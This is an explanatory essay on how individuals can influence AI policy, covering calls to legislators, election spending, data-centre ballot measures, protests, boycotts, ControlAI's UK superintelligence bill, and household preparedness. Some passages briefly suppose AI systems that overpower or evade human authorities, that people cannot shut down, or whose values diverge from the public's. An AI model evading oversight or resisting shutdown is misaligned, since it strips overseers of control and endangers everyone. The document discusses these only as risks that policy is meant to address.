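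A model's output can also reflect values that differ from the public's. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that an investigation of 25 leading models found their apparent values were often more extreme than those of average people in 88 countries. It would be unwise to let AI systems determine what the public thinks about restricting AI if people may be losing control of it.

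AI could help in less risky ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes how Team Mirai, a Japanese political party, uses AI to summarise what citizens tell it, and receives each summary only after the citizen has confirmed it. Some participants at the workshop where this came up thought AI would help assemblies more by improving discussions than by adding people. An assembly on extinction risk could use AI to translate documents or find the evidence behind a claim, while its members still do the arguing and voting.

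## What can one person do, and how much difference does it make?

One person's action almost never decides a policy, but some actions change the odds more than people tend to assume. The best evidence is for contacting a state legislator about a specific bill before a vote. Researchers know less about protests and even less about boycotts. Hardly any of this research deals with AI.

### Contacting a representative

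Legislators vote on hundreds of bills and often don't know what their constituents think of a particular one. A constituent can tell them by phone, and the call suggests that the caller may remember the vote at the next election. Reading a summary of the bill and making the call takes about half an hour.

In an experiment described in *Call Your Legislator*, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill against school bullying. Those who did were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Bergan (2015) reports in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect didn't depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was.

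An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a 20-point effect from an average of just three emails per legislator. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it with the Michigan experiment, in which legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls each. The Michigan experiment was too small to show whether 65 calls worked better than 22. If a handful of messages produces most of the effect, the first few callers matter far more than the sixtieth, who adds almost nothing. The post's author thinks such campaigns are very cost-effective, but with only weak to moderate confidence, which seems right given only two experiments.

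In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts, without making any request. Those legislators were much more likely to vote the way their constituents wanted. Coppock's later reanalysis put the effect at nearly twice the original estimate, but he found a coding error and corrected it in *Information Spillovers* (2016), so the larger figure is best ignored. Giving legislators this kind of information could help either side on AI, since one who learns that the district opposes a pause would presumably become less likely to vote for it.

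Getting a meeting is harder than leaving a message. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The group randomly described them either as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the members were described as donors. The experiment did not measure effects on votes, but someone who has never donated should expect to speak to a junior member of staff.

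These results probably carry over best to state bills on AI, such as a requirement to report near misses, because few people call about such bills and many legislators have no settled view. But no rich industry was fighting the Michigan bill, whereas one would fight a ban on superintelligence.

Congress also gets far more messages. Neblo (2025) told a House committee in written testimony that 22% of adults say they contacted their member of Congress in the past year, but that the true share is probably about one in seven. In a House district with 600,000 adults, one in seven would be about 86,000 people a year.

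Bergan (2023), in *Contacting your legislator?*, advises people to cite their sources. Naming the bill also helps. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Sanders–Casar bill is S. 5493 in the Senate, where it went to the Commerce Committee, and H.R. 10538 in the House, where it went to the Oversight Committee. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders intends to revive the bill in the next Congress, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, so later callers will need the new bill numbers.

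### Votes and election money

Voting takes about an hour and affects policy by changing who makes it, but one vote almost never decides a congressional race. Donors can reach many more voters, and in 2026 two donor networks with opposite views on AI regulation spent heavily, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. One of them was Public First (not the polling firm of the same name).

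| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter oversight of AI | Light federal regulation |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

Leading the Future has the better record, but it put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival in the New York primary, but Bores, the author of the state's AI law, still lost. Leading the Future's allies then spent millions on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost too. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis The Intercept published days before the election, which found that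 only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

A $50 donation would be less than a millionth of what Public First spent. It would make much more difference to a local group that needs to print leaflets. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that half the money raised by Public First Action, part of the same network, came from Anthropic. Donors should know this because Anthropic would have to follow the rules it is helping to shape.

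### Did AI decide the midterms?

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and many of them had campaigned against data centres. Candidates with hard-line positions on data centres took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

It is much less clear whether AI caused any of this. In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both findings can be true, since an issue can be a major factor without being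 the main one.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic differences. This doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people who had turned against President Trump for other reasons may then have turned against the projects he promoted. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

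The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, announced a halt to new data centre permits before the election and lost anyway. His opponent said the halt was in name only, so the result is weak evidence about whether a sincere change of position would have kept him in office.

The election could still affect AI policy if politicians believe AI was the deciding issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Representative Casar calling the results an "early tremor" of a bigger upheaval over AI. People who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado will join the House. But a federal law would need 60 votes in the Senate, and the president could veto it.

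### Data centres on the ballot

Local votes gave individuals more influence. On 3 November, people in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, and the side that wanted limits won 40. Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article also cites a campaign group's estimate that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, neighbours knocking on doors had more effect than the companies' spending.

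Barry Blankenship started a group in Trenton, Ohio, after companies proposed two data centres near his home. According to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), 80% of the city's voters then backed a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. A statewide coalition of lawyers and residents helped more than a dozen communities draft their measures. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) reports that voters in Piqua removed three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project. A resident can vote on such a measure in minutes, or help get one onto the ballot, which can take months of evenings.

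This is strong evidence that residents can stop a data centre from being built, but weak evidence that they can reduce extinction risk. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that some of the new limits last only 180 days. Companies can also build in the next county, or train larger models in existing data centres, which may become more valuable because they face less competition.

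Most opponents had other aims. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce warns that communities will lose investment, jobs and tax revenue. Someone who votes for a limit only because of extinction risk is asking the town to accept those losses for very little extra safety.

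### Protest

A peaceful protest can put a subject in the news and show politicians that people care enough to give up half a day for it. The effect is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already changing. To get around this, researchers have compared places where it rained on the day of a protest with places that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics, so the comparison works a little like an experiment.

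Andreas Madestam and colleagues used the weather to study the effect of protests by the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Places with dry weather had bigger rallies, and more of their residents voted Republican in 2010. The researchers estimated that each extra protester led to 7 to 14 extra Republican votes. Members of Congress from those places also voted more conservatively. However, neighbouring counties tend to get the same weather, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than its map of rallies suggests.

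Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violent protests had the opposite effect. Wasow used rainfall to estimate that they moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the election. Violence against AI companies would do harm, and it would probably also help the other side.

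Neither case is much like AI. The civil rights movement had huge numbers of supporters, and its nonviolent protests achieved most when authorities attacked marchers in front of reporters. The Tea Party had a major party ready to adopt its demands. The London march against extinction risk drew about 300 people. PauseAI, an international group that wants a halt to the most powerful systems, has held mostly small demonstrations since 2023. In August 2025 it published a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise on safety. The letter attracted attention, but there is no good evidence that PauseAI's protests have changed a law or delayed a model.

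### Comments, conversations and boycotts

A good comment on a proposed rule takes an hour or two to write, and officials must address any serious objection it raises. Steven Balla and colleagues found that the US Environmental Protection Agency responded more to detailed technical comments than to mass campaigns. A nurse, for example, could explain what happened on her ward when the booking system failed. People should have chances to comment in the next few years through New York's new AI office and California's work on audit criteria.

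Talking to friends takes the least time, and the message could spread if they talk to others. Ordinary campaigning persuades few people. When Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, their best estimate of its average effect on how Americans voted in general elections was zero. But in an earlier experiment, they found that a ten-minute conversation at the door, in which canvassers asked voters to talk about their own experiences instead of reciting arguments to them, reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Views on AI are less settled than party loyalties, so they may be easier to change, though nobody has tested this kind of conversation on extinction risk.

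Cancelling a chatbot subscription takes five minutes, and the loss to the company is tiny. About 1.7 million people would have to cancel a $20 monthly subscription for a year to reduce the revenue of a company that takes in $40 billion a year by 1%. Boycotts seem to work mainly through bad publicity. The sociologist Brayden King studied American boycotts that reached the national news and found that companies made some concessions in roughly a quarter of cases. Those boycotts were unusually prominent, so the success rate for all boycotts is surely lower. A boycott could also hurt the wrong company if customers switch to a less careful competitor.

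### Using one's job

People who work for AI companies have influence that the public lacks, because their employers can't easily replace them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew after the Bores race, amid what NDTV Profit describes as massive pushback from the company's employees. He may have had other reasons, but it is quite plausible that the employees influenced him, since they objected to this particular spending and it stopped soon afterwards.

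The effect of "Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by AI employees, is harder to judge. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also called for "pacing" AI development, but they may have reached that view independently or in response to the same incidents. Employees can also give evidence to lawmakers. In October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk, with witnesses from AI companies and people who had recently left them. Such hearings can put insiders' testimony on the public record, although a city council can't halt frontier development.

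Speaking out may take only a few hours, but it can end someone's career, and whistleblowers have limited legal protection. People in other jobs can do something useful at less risk. A hospital manager can refuse to buy an AI agent unless staff can switch it off and do the work themselves, and a union can ask for the same in its next contract.

### ControlAI and the British Parliament

ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, shows what a small organised group can and can't achieve. It drafted the bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage British security by overpowering or evading human authorities. A few days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy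 Burnham, to support it. The government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* lists more than 125 British lawmakers who support its campaign, and says they do so partly because constituents have sent thousands of messages. The group has an interest in saying that, but the claim has some basis. ControlAI had been briefing lawmakers since November 2024, and The Guardian reported in December 2025 that scores of parliamentarians had joined a call to regulate the most powerful systems. That support came before the July breach, so the breach can't have caused it.

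Later support is harder to credit to the campaign. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, wrote that Jacob Coxon's warning when he left Anthropic "caused lawmakers the world over to wake up" (*Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). If so, some of the lawmakers who signed in September might have signed even if no constituent had contacted them.

The bill wouldn't exist in this form if ControlAI hadn't written it. The group probably also caused some of the lawmakers' support, but government policy on superintelligence has not changed. ControlAI could learn more about its effect by copying the Michigan experiment. It could choose at random which lawmakers its volunteers write to first, then compare their support with that of lawmakers nobody has contacted yet.

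### One hour, spent two ways

Suppose someone wants her state to pass a bill on AI safety. She can spend an hour phoning her two state legislators, one in each chamber, or go to a rally that takes three hours with travel. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

- Calls work as well as in Michigan, and each adds an equal share of the 12-point effect.
- Each extra person at the rally adds 7 to 14 votes for a candidate who supports the bill, as in the Tea Party study.
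- The district has 40,000 voters, and the result is equally likely to be anywhere from a 10-point defeat to a 10-point win. The lead can then fall anywhere in a range of 8,000 votes, so each extra vote has a 1-in-8,000 chance of deciding the seat.
- The rival candidate would vote against the bill.

| | Phone calls | Rally |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | calls per legislator ÷ (0.12 × 2 calls an hour) | 3 hours × 8,000 ÷ extra votes |
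| Best case | 22 ÷ 0.24 = about 90 hours | 24,000 ÷ 14 = about 1,700 hours |
| Worst case | 65 ÷ 0.24 = about 270 hours | 24,000 ÷ 7 = about 3,400 hours |

The bottom rows show the average number of hours it takes to change one legislator's vote on the bill. The calls look at least six times as effective, but different assumptions could greatly reduce that advantage. If a new legislator votes on ten AI bills instead of one, the rally takes only about 170 to 340 hours per changed vote. If calls about AI work only a tenth as well as calls about bullying, the calls take about 900 to 2,700 hours. In a safe seat, the rally would have almost no effect on the election, though it might still influence the incumbent.

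Changing one legislator's vote usually doesn't change whether a bill passes. If a single vote decides one bill in a hundred, an hour of calls has between a 1-in-27,000 and a 1-in-9,000 chance of getting the bill passed.

An hour of calls about a bill could still be worthwhile if the bill mattered enough. If the bill lowered the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save an average of 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, and the hour of calls would save about three to nine. But the 0.001 is a guess that nobody can check. An opponent could guess that the same bill would delay a cure by a week, and calculate that calling the same two offices to oppose it would save a similarly large number of lives.

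### For people who oppose restriction

People who think a pause or ban would do more harm than good can take all the same steps, and in some ways their task is easier, because 41 US senators can usually block a bill that the other 59 support. Calls against a bill probably work much like calls for one, although the Michigan and New Hampshire experiments didn't test that.

Specific objections are probably more useful than general enthusiasm for AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), for example, argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. A patient waiting for a treatment, or the owner of a small firm that adapts AI models, could tell a legislator how a delay would hurt them.

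People who want to join a group can look at Leading the Future. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the group says it wants a national framework for AI instead of differing state laws. Its largest donors have given tens of millions of dollars, so a small gift would matter as little there as at Public First. Supporters of data centres could do more in their own towns, by pressing developers to pay for their own power supply and to consult residents before they apply. Someone who would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI could help a school or clinic fix its computer security, which needs no new law.

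### Preparing at home

Personal preparation can help with smaller disruptions from AI. A cyberattack could interrupt electricity, card payments or phone service, and an emergency shutdown could switch off a model that a clinic or an employer relies on. Sweden's government advises households to be able to manage for a week without outside help. That means having water, food that needs no cooking, any regular medicines, a battery radio and some cash. A family can gather most of this in an afternoon.

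Criminals can use AI to imitate a relative's voice, so families can agree on a code word or always ring back on a number they know. Paper copies of important phone numbers and an offline copy of irreplaceable files cost almost nothing. Savings that cover a few months' expenses would help someone who loses a job to automation. These precautions are worthwhile even if AI never causes a serious problem, because storms can also cut people off from their phones and files, and people lose jobs for other reasons.

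Personal emergency preparations wouldn't protect anyone from extinction. A week's supplies are useful because other people will restore the power and refill the shops by the end of the week. Waiting indoors helps a family survive fallout because fallout weakens over time, but an AI system that people couldn't shut down might not weaken. A remote, well-stocked bunker might get its owner through an engineered epidemic that killed most people elsewhere, but if the disaster could reach everyone, the bunker would at best delay the owner's death. Building it also wouldn't make the disaster less likely.
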